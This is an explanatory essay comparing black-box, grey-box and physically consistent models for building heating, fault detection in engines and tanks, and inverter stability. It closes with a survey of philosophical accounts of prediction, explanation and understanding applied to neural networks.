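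The researchers set the starting values of these constants by rules of thumb, such as assuming that full heating warms the room by 1 degree in two hours. With 15-minute steps and heating measured as a share of full power, this rule makes *a* about 0.125. A similar rule makes *b* and *c* about 0.0025 each. One step at full power raises the temperature by 0.125 degrees, of which about 0.08 degrees remains a day later. The computer then adjusts the constants and the network together.

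For one bedroom, the average error of this model was 0.31 degrees an hour ahead and 0.88 degrees three days ahead. A simple resistance-capacitance model was more accurate an hour ahead, with an average error of 0.19 degrees, but less accurate three days ahead, with an average error of 1.48 degrees.

In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) extended the design to three connected rooms and compared it with more alternatives.

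| Model | Correct direction guaranteed | Average error over three days (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear grey-box | Yes | 1.79 |
| Linear grey-box with a network fitted afterwards | Yes | 1.50 |
| Recurrent network | No | 1.27 |
| Recurrent network with a physics penalty | No | 1.37 |
| Physically consistent networks, three versions | Yes | 1.17–1.25 |

The two recurrent networks without a guarantee gave almost the same forecast whether a room was heated, cooled or left alone. Yet their errors, 1.27 and 1.37 degrees, were smaller than those of the two linear grey-box models, which respond in the right direction. The penalty made little difference. It applied only to responses in the wrong direction, so a network that ignored the heating would have incurred no penalty.

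The guarantee covers the direction of the response, but not its size. A model with a tenth of the true value of *a* would still satisfy it, but its what-if responses would be far too weak, as Chronos-2's were on simulated plants. The guarantee also doesn't cover the effect of sunshine, which the network computes. Di Natale and colleagues found that the final constants could vary with the random start, and that unrealistic starting values could make the solution much worse. Both papers tested only predictions, so they don't show how well such a model would control the apartment.

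### Two controllers on one robot arm

A robot arm allows a more direct comparison, because engineers can return it to the same position and repeat the same task. Paraiso Salah El-Dine, Hashemi and Werner (2012), in *Black-box versus grey-box LPV identification to control a mechanical system*, compared the two kinds of model on an arm that could move in three independent ways. Their models were linear, but the coefficients changed with the arm's operating conditions, much like the blended local models described earlier. They fitted a black-box model to recorded inputs and outputs and built a grey-box model. They then designed a controller from each and had the arm follow a set path.

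The controller from the black-box model performed reasonably, and the one from the grey-box model performed better. The researchers also ran two standard controllers on the arm for comparison. They recommend the black-box approach when a physical model is unavailable or too complicated to use in designing a controller. The result comes from one arm whose mechanics the engineers could write down, so it is weak evidence about robots with, say, soft or badly worn parts.

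### What field comparisons cannot separate

Two models may perform differently in the field because of the people who built them. Raisch and colleagues cite a study by David Blum and colleagues that fitted a grey-box building model with either narrow or wide limits on its constants. Setting narrow limits takes careful analysis of the building. The model's error was 0.86 with narrow limits and 1.72 with wide ones, and the cost of control differed by 20 per cent. Someone who compared a network with only the wide-limits model could have blamed the physics for the poor fit. Di Natale and colleagues also acknowledge that a better physics-based model than their simple one might exist.

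Data quality also affects the comparison. A network trained on a building's ordinary operation may make poor predictions that would improve if it were trained on data with varied heating. WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, while the data for some competing models stopped at 2018 or 2019. Its advantage could come from the extra years, its starting data or the design of the network.

In the study by Raisch and colleagues, the computer could find the exact best plan for a grey-box model because that problem has a simple mathematical form. For the network, it improved the plan in small steps and stopped after 200. Some of the cost of 5,503 may therefore come from poor planning rather than from the network's predictions.

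These differences remain even when controllers are tested in the same building. Bünning and colleagues tested controllers side by side in two nearly identical bedrooms, in the same weather, but one bedroom had an extra outside wall and lost more heat at night. They note that such experiments cannot be repeated exactly because the weather is never exactly the same.

### Where black-box models have the advantage

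Black-box models are much faster than very large physical calculations. An AI weather model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a conventional model needs a supercomputer. In buildings, where the physical calculation is short, black-box models are slower. Bünning and colleagues' computer took 0.2 seconds to plan with the linear model and 3 seconds with the neural network.

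Engineers can also apply the same network design to many buildings without writing equations for each. That advantage is shrinking, because networks can now help fit grey-box models. Raisch and colleagues trained a network on 32 simulated buildings to estimate resistances and capacities from temperature records. It took about 12 minutes for a new building, whereas the usual search took more than five hours for each starting guess. The network's estimates also gave more accurate predictions on average in both the simulated and the real buildings.

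The case for a black-box component is strongest when an effect is hard to write down in equations. The sunshine that enters a room depends on the time, the season, the direction of the windows and the trees or buildings outside. For their linear grey-box model, Di Natale and colleagues had to calculate the sunshine on each window, using a method that suited the apartment they studied but not buildings in general. Their physically consistent networks learned the effect from an ordinary sunshine measurement and the time, and still predicted better than the grey-box model.

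## Finding faults with each kind of model

An engineer with a good model of a healthy machine can detect a fault when the machine's measurements drift away from the model's output. Fault detection means noticing that something is wrong, and fault isolation means working out which part is responsible. A dashboard warning light provides only detection. A mechanic also needs isolation to know which part to replace, and needs to know the fault's severity to decide whether the car is safe to drive home.

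Detecting a fault without isolating its source can lead to needless aborts and delays. Computers on the Space Shuttle's main engines compared critical readings, such as pump speed, with limits that engineers had set from judgement and experience. A simple limit check cannot distinguish a failing engine from a failing sensor. Pill, Jung and colleagues report in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* that faulty sensors caused aborted ground tests, delayed launches and the launch abort of flight STS-51-F.

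### Residuals and thresholds

Engineers usually detect faults using the residual, which is the measured output minus the model's output. If the model is accurate and the machine is healthy, the residual contains only noise. The engineer chooses a threshold and treats any larger residual as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms.

Adding up residuals over time makes small faults easier to detect. Jung (2020), in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, uses a standard method called the cumulative sum test:

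S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − ν)

where r is the residual and ν is a small allowance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a fault adds 0.5 to every residual. A single residual then exceeds a threshold of 3 about once in 160 readings. With an allowance of 0.25, the sum grows by 0.25 per reading on average and passes 10 after about 40 readings. Without a fault it tends to fall back to zero, and it passes 10 only about once in 2,000 readings.

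What a residual reveals depends on what the machine is doing. Take a room with a heat resistance R of 5 degrees per kilowatt and a capacity C of 2 kilowatt-hours per degree. With hourly readings, and leaving out sunshine, the heat equation becomes

T(k+1) = aT(k) + bTo(k) + cP(k)

where T is the indoor temperature, To the outdoor temperature and P the heating power. The coefficients are a = exp(−1/(RC)), b = 1 − a and c = R(1 − a), or 0.905, 0.095 and 0.476.

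When it is 0 degrees outside, 4 kilowatts of heating keep this room at 20 degrees. The table shows the residual, in degrees, an hour after R falls to 4, as if somebody had left a window ajar, or C falls to 1.6, as if somebody had drained a 340-litre water tank in the room.

| Fault | Heating stays at 4 kW | Heating goes off |
|---|---|---|
| R falls to 4 | −0.47 | −0.45 |
| C falls to 1.6 | 0 | −0.45 |

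The fall in C produces no residual while the heating is on, because a room at a steady temperature neither stores nor releases heat. With the heating off, the two faults produce the same residual, so the engineer could tell that there was a fault but not which one.

The residual also depends on how the engineer runs the model. If the thermometer starts reading 1 degree too high, an accurate simulation gives a residual of 1 degree for as long as the fault lasts, because it doesn't use the thermometer's readings. One-step prediction uses the latest faulty reading, so after the first hour its residual is only 1 − a, or about 0.1 degrees.

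### Residuals that respond to particular faults

To isolate a fault, engineers can build several models that each cover a different part of the machine. Ideally, a fault then disturbs only the residuals of the models that include the faulty part. Engineers call these structured residuals.

Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, tried this on a simulated pair of tanks with sensors for both levels and both outflows. He assumed the engineer knows which quantities affect one another but not the formulas. From that knowledge he built seven neural models and trained them only on fault-free data. One predicted the first tank's outflow from its level. A leak in the tank doesn't change that relation, but a fault in the level sensor does.

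When Jung simulated a leak in the first tank, two residuals changed clearly. The models used to compute them shared two elements, the water balance of the first tank and the sensor on its outflow. That reduced the possible causes from eight to two. The water balance was the correct one, although none of the networks had been trained on data from a leak. A blocked outlet on the second tank also left two possible causes, including the correct one.

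A third residual should have reacted to the leak, which would have left the water balance as the only suspect. It did not react, probably because its network was not accurate enough. A quiet residual is therefore weak evidence that the parts it covers are sound. An engineer who took every quiet residual as proof would have ruled out both suspects.

Jung's 2020 paper applied the method to a real car engine, using a 94-equation description of its air flow. Four residuals together separated most of the faults. The exception was a leak in the intake manifold, the chamber that feeds air to the cylinders, which looked much like a fault in the manifold's pressure sensor. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023) reports simulations in which a neural method detected a smoothly growing fault in one sensor but did not isolate it.

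### Naming a fault from its coefficients

Another approach is to keep refitting the model to recent data and watch its parameters. Here are the room's coefficients before and after each fault.

| Room | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.476 |
| R falls to 4 | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0.470 |
| C falls to 1.6 | 0.882 | 0.118 | 0.588 |

Two of the three coefficients change identically. Someone who had fitted a, b and c as a black-box model could see that the room had changed, and that c behaves differently in the two cases, but would have no reason to connect either pattern with a window or a water tank. The heat equation supplies that connection. Because c = R(1 − a),

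R = c/(1 − a)

C = −1/(R ln a)

In the second row, 0.470/0.118 gives an R of about 4, and C is again 2. In the third, 0.588/0.118 gives an R of about 5, and C is 1.6. The fitted numbers have not changed, but knowing what they stand for turns the black-box model into a grey-box one.

The physical parameters also show how severe a fault is. If R is 4 instead of 5, the room loses a quarter more heat for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, so holding it at 20 degrees takes 5 kilowatts instead of 4.

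The ratio c/(1 − a) is the number of degrees by which each kilowatt eventually warms the room. An engineer could therefore estimate R from a neural network too, by running it with constant heating until the predicted temperature settled. The estimate would be only as accurate as the network's predictions of how the room responds to such changes in heating, which can be poor when the training data come from ordinary thermostat control.

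Even with the right formula, an error of only 0.01 in the estimate of a gives an R of 4.5 or 5.6 instead of 5, an error about half as large as the fault.

Diagnosis with the formulas is also limited to the faults they include. Suppose the heater wears and delivers 80 per cent of its recorded power. Then a stays the same and c falls to 0.381, so the formulas give an R of 4 and a C of 2.5, although neither has changed. This is an identifiability problem, because the fit gives only two independent numbers for three unknowns, R, C and the heater's efficiency. An engineer who looked only at R would inspect the walls, but the simultaneous change in C is a hint that something else is wrong.

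### Faults that feedback hides

If a thermostat controlled the heating, anyone who watched only the temperature would miss the open window, because the thermostat would keep the room at 20 degrees by raising the heating from 4 to 5 kilowatts. The integral controller described earlier made up for a worn actuator in much the same way. An engineer who also recorded the heating could still find R by dividing 20 degrees by 5 kilowatts, which gives 4. But the more steadily the thermostat held the temperature, the less evidence the record would contain of a fault that changed C, and a perfectly steady temperature would leave none.

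Feedback can also turn a sensor fault into a real change in the system. If the thermostat's thermometer reads 1 degree too high, the thermostat lets the room cool to 19 degrees, and the heating falls to 3.8 kilowatts. The record then shows a room at 20 degrees that needs only 3.8 kilowatts, as if better insulation had raised R to 5.3. Jung found that a fault in the car engine's manifold pressure sensor also changed the pressure reading at the intercooler, which cools the air before it reaches the manifold.

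### Six diagnosis systems on one engine

*A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) compares the diagnosis systems that six teams built for the same Volvo engine. Each team received one fault-free and seven faulty records of about half an hour, and a physical model with unknown constants. The faults were errors in the intercooler pressure, manifold pressure and air-flow sensors, and a leak in the manifold. The organisers tested the systems on fault sizes absent from the training data. For example, the faulty manifold pressure sensor always read too low in training but read too high in some tests.

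The isolation column shows how often a system ranked the true fault first once it had correctly detected a fault.

| Approach | False alarms | Detection | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked coefficients of four equations | 0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| Neuro-fuzzy rules on sensor statistics | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| Small networks with trained classifiers | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| Matching of statistical distributions | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
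| Autoencoders with trained classifiers | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |
| Deep network with a classifier | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |

The false-alarm figures are averages over records that were fault-free for only the first two minutes, except for one that was fault-free throughout. All six systems did well on that record.

The system with the best isolation came from the University of Bergamo. It used four short equations whose terms came mostly from the physics of engines. The first, for example, was

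intercooler pressure = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x²

where x is the position of the throttle. The computer updated the coefficients at every reading and gave old readings less weight, so they reflected roughly the last one to three minutes of driving. The team then used a table of which coefficients react to which fault. Those of the third equation moved when either the air-flow sensor failed or the manifold leaked. Those of the fourth moved for the leak but not for the air-flow sensor, so a change in the third equation alone pointed to the sensor.

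This result favours short equations with physically chosen terms, but it is not evidence for full physical modelling. The coefficients were not physical constants like R, and the team read the table's patterns from the labelled faulty records instead of deriving them. Jung and colleagues note that all the teams made limited use of the physical model. The systems also differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to physics alone.

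One participant, Anna Sztyber-Betley of the Warsaw University of Technology, tried to derive from the physical model which residuals should react to which faults. With one method, every candidate model was sensitive to every fault, which made it impossible to isolate the faults. She traced the problem to the engine's feedback loops and interconnections, and trained classifiers instead.

In its own team's test, the deep network had isolated the fault in 80 to 99.6 per cent of cases, depending on the fault, but on the organisers' test this fell to 37.2 per cent. The team had drawn its training and test readings from the same records, so both contained the same fault sizes and the same drives. When the intercooler sensor read 10 per cent too high, as in training, the autoencoder system detected and correctly named the fault almost every time. At 15 per cent, which was not in its training data,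 it always detected the fault but never named it correctly.

The neuro-fuzzy system was more cautious. When it could not isolate a fault, it usually reported the fault as unknown, which at least does not send a mechanic to the wrong part. The competition did not score severity estimates, so its results cannot be used to compare the systems on that task.

### Unfamiliar conditions that look like faults

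A residual is large whenever the model is wrong, whether the machine has broken or is merely operating in a new way. This problem affected the detector that won a 2025 competition on the same engine, described by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*. Their detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They trained it on fault-free driving, so that poor reconstruction would suggest a fault. If it flagged 80 per cent of the readings over seven seconds, the alarm came on and stayed on for the rest of the drive.

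On the supplied records, the system had a detection rate of 87 per cent and no false alarms. When the organisers tested it on a new cycle of city driving, the detection rate rose to 100 per cent, but the false-alarm rate averaged 52.6 per cent and reached 91.3 per cent on a fault-free drive. The perfect detection rate therefore means little, because an alarm that is nearly always on will catch every fault.

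The isolation part of the system worked better in city driving than the detection part. It used four small networks, whose inputs were chosen using the engine's physical structure, and a classifier that interpreted their residuals. It gave the true fault an average probability of 66.2 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent for the same kinds of fault in the supplied data. The physical structure may have helped, but the comparison is loose because isolation and detection are different tasks.

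One remedy is to let the system draw no conclusion when its predictions are too uncertain. In *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025) trained several networks for each residual from different random starts. The networks' predictions tend to be close together where training data are plentiful and further apart elsewhere. If three networks predict 19.9, 20.0 and 20.1, the system uses their average, but if they predict 17, 20 and 23, it draws no conclusion. The system also raises its threshold for detecting a fault where the measurements are normally noisier.

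The researchers compared this system with one that had a fixed threshold and always gave a judgement.

| Test bed | False alarms, fixed system | False alarms, cautious system | Missed faults, fixed system | Missed faults, cautious system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated tanks | 4.3% | 1.2% | 14% | 17% |
| Truck exhaust treatment | 15.0% | 3.7% | 37% | 51% |
| Car engine | 2.5% | 0.5% | 35% | 38% |

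The cautious system missed more faults because a fault can itself push a machine into unfamiliar conditions, where the system raises no alarm. Mohammadi and colleagues accept these missed faults because of how their system isolates faults. It starts with every fault as a possible explanation, and each alarm eliminates the faults that could not have caused it. A false alarm can therefore eliminate the true fault, while a missed alarm leaves it among the possible explanations.

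Basing the networks' structure on physics did not always make them behave as intended. In the simulated tanks, one residual kept responding to a fault that should not have affected it. The network had learned correlations between the signals instead of the true dynamics.

### When labelled faults favour a black box

With enough labelled examples, a classifier can isolate faults without a formula. Given many records of the room with each fault, it could learn that a c of 0.470 goes with an open window and a c of 0.588 with a drained tank. The engine systems that failed on new fault sizes had been nearly perfect on familiar ones. An owner who has records of every common fault, at many sizes and in many conditions, may well do better with a black-box classifier, which can also use patterns that nobody has put into an equation.

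Labels can also improve a system that already has physical structure. Coursey and colleagues first isolated faults by applying a threshold to each residual and looking up the resulting pattern in a table derived from the engine's structure. This worked only moderately well on noisy data. A classifier trained on the labelled faults isolated faults better using the same residuals.

The size of the fault also affects how much a physical model helps. *Hybrid Model-Data Fault Diagnosis for Wafer Handler Robots* (2024) compared two classifiers for robots that carry silicon wafers. One received raw inputs and outputs, and the other received a physical model's estimates of the fault. The second isolated faults better overall, but the raw data were good enough to identify a broken belt, a large fault. Even a system with labels can miss small faults. In the supplied engine data, Coursey and colleagues'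 detector flagged a 6-millimetre leak for 95 per cent of the time it was present, but a 4-millimetre leak for only 14 per cent.

Labelled fault data is scarce because, as Pill and colleagues point out, faults are rare and companies often keep their data confidential. Nobody can safely cause serious faults in a rocket engine just to record them. Their competition therefore supplied a simulator of one such engine, with errors below 10 per cent. However, a classifier trained on simulated faults may learn the simulator's errors too.

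### Assumptions that exclude the fault

A grey-box model can miss a fault if its physical knowledge describes only the healthy machine, but it can also avoid errors that black-box models make. In *Explainable Eigenvalue-Based Identification of Inverter Dynamics*, Qing, Singh and Batzelis fitted several models to simulated power inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid. An inverter is stable if its oscillations die away after a disturbance. Two black-box methods wrongly classified two stable inverters as unstable, while the grey-box model classified both correctly. For one oscillation that decayed at a rate of 10 per second, the grey-box model estimated a decay rate of 10.6, while one of the black-box methods estimated that the oscillation was growing at a rate of 8.7.

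But Qing and colleagues had constrained every oscillation in the grey-box model to decay, because the data came from stable operation. The inverter would therefore have been judged stable even if it was becoming unstable. The researchers had also restricted the frequency and damping of each oscillation to ranges expected of an inverter. Those ranges limit the possible decay rates, so the accurate estimate of 10.6 did not come from the data alone. To find faults, an engineer has to leave free whatever a fault could change. For example, a loss of insulation could not be detected with a model of the room that fixed R at 5.

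## Philosophical accounts of prediction and understanding

An engineer who isolates a fault, such as an open window that makes a room cool too fast, has explained something. Philosophers have long argued about how such an explanation differs from a prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that the two share one logical form. Each deduces an event from general laws and particular facts, and the same argument is a prediction if given before the event and an explanation if given afterwards. For example, if the level h of a tank obeys dh/dt = −√h + u and the inflow u is held at 2, it follows that the level will settle at 4. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, draws the same parallel for laws that only make an outcome probable.

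According to this symmetry thesis, every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. If the second claim were true, a model that predicted well would also explain what it predicted.

The standard counterexample to the second claim is a falling barometer. It reliably precedes storms, so it is good grounds for predicting one, but it does not explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand would not cause rain. Engineers' records contain many correlations of this kind. In the house with a thermostat, a heating power of 3 kilowatts was a reliable sign of a cold day, but turning up the heating does not make the weather colder.

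A true law can give predictions that fail to explain, too. From a steady level of 4, the tank equation also lets us deduce that the inflow is 2. The deduction is valid, but the water level is not the reason why the pump delivers that much. (Philosophers usually make this point with a flagpole, whose height one can deduce from the length of its shadow.)

Michael Scriven attacked the first claim with the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, so the infection seems to explain a patient's paresis. But most untreated patients never develop it, so a doctor would have predicted that this patient would not. Hempel replied that the infection was only part of the explanation. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) he defended the first claim and left the second open.

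### Two cultures of statistics

Leo Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect, drew a similar distinction within statistics in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Most statisticians, 98 per cent by his estimate, assumed a form for the process behind the data, estimated its parameters and interpreted them. The rest treated the process as unknown and looked for any function that predicted new data well. Breiman thought the majority often mistook conclusions about their models for conclusions about nature. Someone who took the precise but false outflow constant as a fact about the tank with the unnoticed tap would be making this mistake.

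In the discussion published with the paper, David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, and that making such predictions takes some knowledge of the process. The results from the simulated buildings described earlier support both men, because the neural network that predicted temperatures best was far worse than the best grey-box model at planning the heating.

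Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) distinguishes modelling that tests a causal theory from modelling that forecasts new cases. Shmueli shows that a false model can predict better than the true one, even when the true one is available. Researchers nonetheless often assume that a model good for one purpose is good for the other.

Suppose the temperature of a room depends on the heating and, very slightly, on the wind. A typical change in the wind shifts the temperature by 0.1 degrees, and random errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. An engineer has 25 readings in which heating and wind varied independently. The estimate of the wind's effect has a standard error of 0.2, so including the wind adds about 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected squared error of a forecast. Leaving it out adds only 0.1², or 0.01. The false model, which omits the wind, therefore predicts better on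 average until the engineer has 100 readings. In general, a model that leaves something out tends to predict better when the data are few or noisy, when the missing effect is small, or when the missing quantity is closely correlated with one the model already includes.

A prediction contest cannot show which model is closer to the truth. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations in a table and is right 83 per cent of the time. The other computes ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and is right 76 per cent of the time. Someone who equates understanding with test scores will prefer the table. But only the formula can be adapted to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, because the table has no term for gravity. Changing g in the formula reduces the predicted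 fall in two seconds from 19.6 metres to 3.2.

### What understanding requires

Chen and colleagues report that the philosopher James Woodward traces understanding to the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" On this account, the barometer predicts the weather but does not explain it, because moving the needle would not change the weather. The account also distinguishes cause from effect in the tank. A larger inflow would raise the level, but raising the level by pouring in a bucket of water would not make the pump deliver more.

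Other philosophers add that a person must grasp the explanation. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart, 2025) sets out Alison Hills's account of this in detail. Hills requires the person to have a correct belief about what explains what, and to be able to follow the explanation, put it in their own words, and reason from cause to effect and back, including in slightly different cases. The earlier room, kept 20 degrees warmer than outdoors, needs 5 kilowatts instead of 4 once an open window has cut R from 5 to 4. Someone who understands this can work out that an R of 2.5 would mean 8 kilowatts, and that a room needing 10 kilowatts has an R of 2. An operator who has only memorised that 5 kilowatts means the window is open cannot work out either figure.

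Henk de Regt argues that understanding requires a theory its users find intelligible, meaning that they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. A person who knows the heat equation can see that a draughtier room needs more heating. A simulation that divides the same room into a million cells may use better physics and still not be intelligible in this sense. Intelligibility also depends on the user's skill, so the same model can be intelligible to its builder but not to a less skilled operator.

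Feeling that one has understood is no substitute for these abilities. J. D. Trout pointed out that people have had this feeling about explanations that explained very little. A short equation can easily produce it, even if the equation makes physically impossible predictions, such as a water level below the bottom of the tank.

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation has to be true to provide understanding, since scientists learn a good deal from frictionless planes and other things that don't exist. Beisbart tries to stay neutral on this and other disputes. He reduces the existing accounts of understanding to five conditions: there is an explanation, it is correct in its main respects, and the person who understands accepts it, has good reason to accept it, and can reason with it.

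### Whether opacity is the obstacle

By these standards a neural network looks unpromising, because its workings are hard to follow. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that this is the wrong worry, because scientists rarely need to know everything about how a model works inside. For example, someone who learns about the climate from a simulation doesn't need to know which of two methods the computer used to calculate a factorial.

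Sullivan's main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he first ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. The model shows how mild preferences could divide a town, and nobody has to track each coin to see that. Researchers had to study real neighbourhoods to find out whether such preferences did divide any real town. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

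Sullivan then compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque. The first recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the appearance of a mole with cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs attention. The second, trained on the records of some 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, probably because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test was little help in identifying who had the condition. This suggests that its predictions depended partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicted people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs, often correctly. Its designers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile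 pictures. Since the networks are about equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference in understanding came from the evidence connecting their inputs with what they predict.

Tim Räz and Beisbart object that such a network gives people some grasp of how things in a field are connected, but not of why a particular patient is ill. Beisbart adds that strong evidence may show only that a network tracks correlations accurately. For example, the link between barometer readings and the weather is extremely well tested but does not explain storms.

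Sullivan could reply that the link has to connect the causes or dependencies in the model with those in the world. But then somebody has to find out which dependencies the network relies on, and that means examining at least some of its inner workings. Sullivan partly accepts this. She grants that people can understand very little from a model if they know only its inputs and outputs, and she relies on tests that show which parts of an image influenced a network's answer. Her argument works against the demand that people follow every weight, but not against a weaker demand for transparency.

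### Whether a network contains an explanation

Beisbart considers a scientist who has trained a network on past weather, obtained a correct forecast of a storm, and knows little else about the network. He asks whether she now understands why the storm occurred, and begins by writing the forecast as an argument:

1. Today's measurements have certain values.
2. Tomorrow's weather depends on today's in the way that the network's function specifies.
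3. So tomorrow there will be a storm.

The second premise is not a known law, and it names no cause or mechanism. The scientist cannot tell whether it can be broken down into premises that name one. She therefore has no explanation to accept or to reason with, and fails to meet most of the five conditions. At best she can believe that the network contains an explanation, just as someone can believe that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where it is themselves.

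A conventional weather simulation may be just as hard to follow, but its programmers know that it contains laws because they wrote the equations of fluid motion into it. Similarly, the graph network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation already had his laws of motion built in. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The phrase also describes grey-box models fairly well, including the risk that the explanation put in was wrong.

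The best objection is that scientists can run a model more than once, with different inputs. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran a statistical climate model with and without human influences, and it reproduced the observed warming only when those influences were included. This let them answer a what-if question without looking inside the model.

Beisbart accepts that repeated runs can identify a cause, and that this contributes to understanding. But the changed input must not be a proxy for another cause that the model omits or cannot separate from it, as it was for the two pumps that had always run at the same voltage. He also holds that a cause is only part of an explanation, because it leaves out how the effect comes about. His negative result therefore applies most strongly to someone who only receives forecasts, and much less to an engineer who can vary the inputs of both the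 network and the real machine.

### What explaining a black box is for

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* (2025), Boge argues that explaining a network that already works has an immediate aim, which is always to make some aspect of the model clear to somebody, and an ultimate aim, which depends on where people use the model.

In science, Boge argues, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomenon, and understanding the network is only a means. In medicine, the ultimate aim may be to save lives. Boge cites a conference where the audience had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15 per cent risk of death and a robot that nobody could explain, with a 2 per cent risk. All but one chose the human. An explanation might persuade patients to accept the safer operation, even if they had no interest in robots. When a company uses a program to rank job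 applicants, the aim may be to make a person answerable for the decision.

He describes three ways scientists can gain such understanding from a successful network. They can find out how the network makes its predictions and adopt the method. They can build a second, explanatory model that matches the predictions, for instance by symbolic regression. Or they can study the predictions directly, which in his view usually gives a weaker kind of understanding. He warns that researchers have mostly tried the second approach on data they already understood well, and that it may be much harder with new data.

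Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that trusting a model's outputs does not require knowing how the model works, because thorough testing can justify that trust. Boge agrees, but replies that scientists want more than trust. This reply is less effective for an engineer who only wants a warm building. The engineer has to worry about whether the tests covered the conditions that will arise, which can be hard to tell, as the Silverbox showed.

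*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends explanations that people construct after a network has given its answer, even if they are only approximate, provided that their limits are stated and researchers test them against the world. Human experts also explain their judgements afterwards. Studies have found that what experts attend to often differs from the reasons they report, yet people still rely on their judgement. The comparison with experts supports trusting a reliable verdict, but gives less support to the explanation that comes with it, because those studies found the experts' own explanations to be unreliable.

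### Fractured understanding

The accounts so far concern what people can understand with the help of a network. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) asks whether the network itself understands anything. By his definition, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising cases, stable rules connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive the property. The definition does not require consciousness or language.

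Freeborn's clearest example is a network that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. He trained it on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered these almost perfectly but failed on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised them. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly the same level. By then, its internal scores had become organised around the sum of the two numbers, on which the rule depends.

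Freeborn contrasts this with an ideal of scientific understanding, in which explicit symbols express a few principles that cover many phenomena and derive them from something more basic. Networks usually fall short of that ideal because they tend to use variables that correspond to nothing natural in the target, and to piece together many rules that each work only locally. He calls this fractured understanding and attributes it to training, since once a patchwork predicts well enough, training puts little pressure on the network to replace it with something more unified. The addition network did make that replacement, helped by a penalty on large weights and a simple rule for it to find. The orbit-predicting network that yielded five different force formulas fits his description of fractured understanding.

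The most serious objection is that the definition is too weak, because it does not require any understanding of causes. Freeborn deliberately leaves causal understanding for later work. A program that forecast storms from barometer readings would seem to qualify, because it would track a real and stable regularity, yet it would wrongly forecast a storm if someone pushed the needle to a low reading. Freeborn's definition helps separate a network that has found a pattern from one that has memorised its data, but an overseer deciding what to change on a machine also needs to know what effect a change would have.

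### The model, its builder and its overseer

These accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they often concern different answers to who or what is supposed to understand. Freeborn writes about the model, while Beisbart writes about a scientist who is the model's builder, having chosen the data and trained the network. A third candidate is the overseer, who has to judge or act on the model's output and may have had no part in building the model.

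In another experiment, Freeborn built a black-box and a grey-box model of the motion of Mars from Tycho Brahe's observations, which include 12 dates when the planet stood opposite the Sun. The black-box model learned two curves that gave the planet's position in the sky for any date. The grey-box model assumed that Mars moves around the Sun in an ellipse, and that the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times. It used the data to find the details of the orbit, then calculated where Mars would appear from the Earth. It estimated the orbital period as 687.05 days, compared with a modern value of about 687. It estimated the eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, as 0.096, compared with a modern value of 0.093.

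Imagine that an official at the court of Rudolf II, Brahe's patron, receives the predictions and has to decide whether to rely on them.

| Bearer | Black-box version | Grey-box version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tracks the rhythm of Mars's motion, including its backward loops | Also tracks the shape of the orbit, within a form chosen by the builder |
| Builder | Can predict positions but not say why Mars speeds up | Can explain the change of speed by the ellipse and the rule of equal areas |
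| Official | Has only the predictions | Has only the predictions until someone teaches them the explanation |

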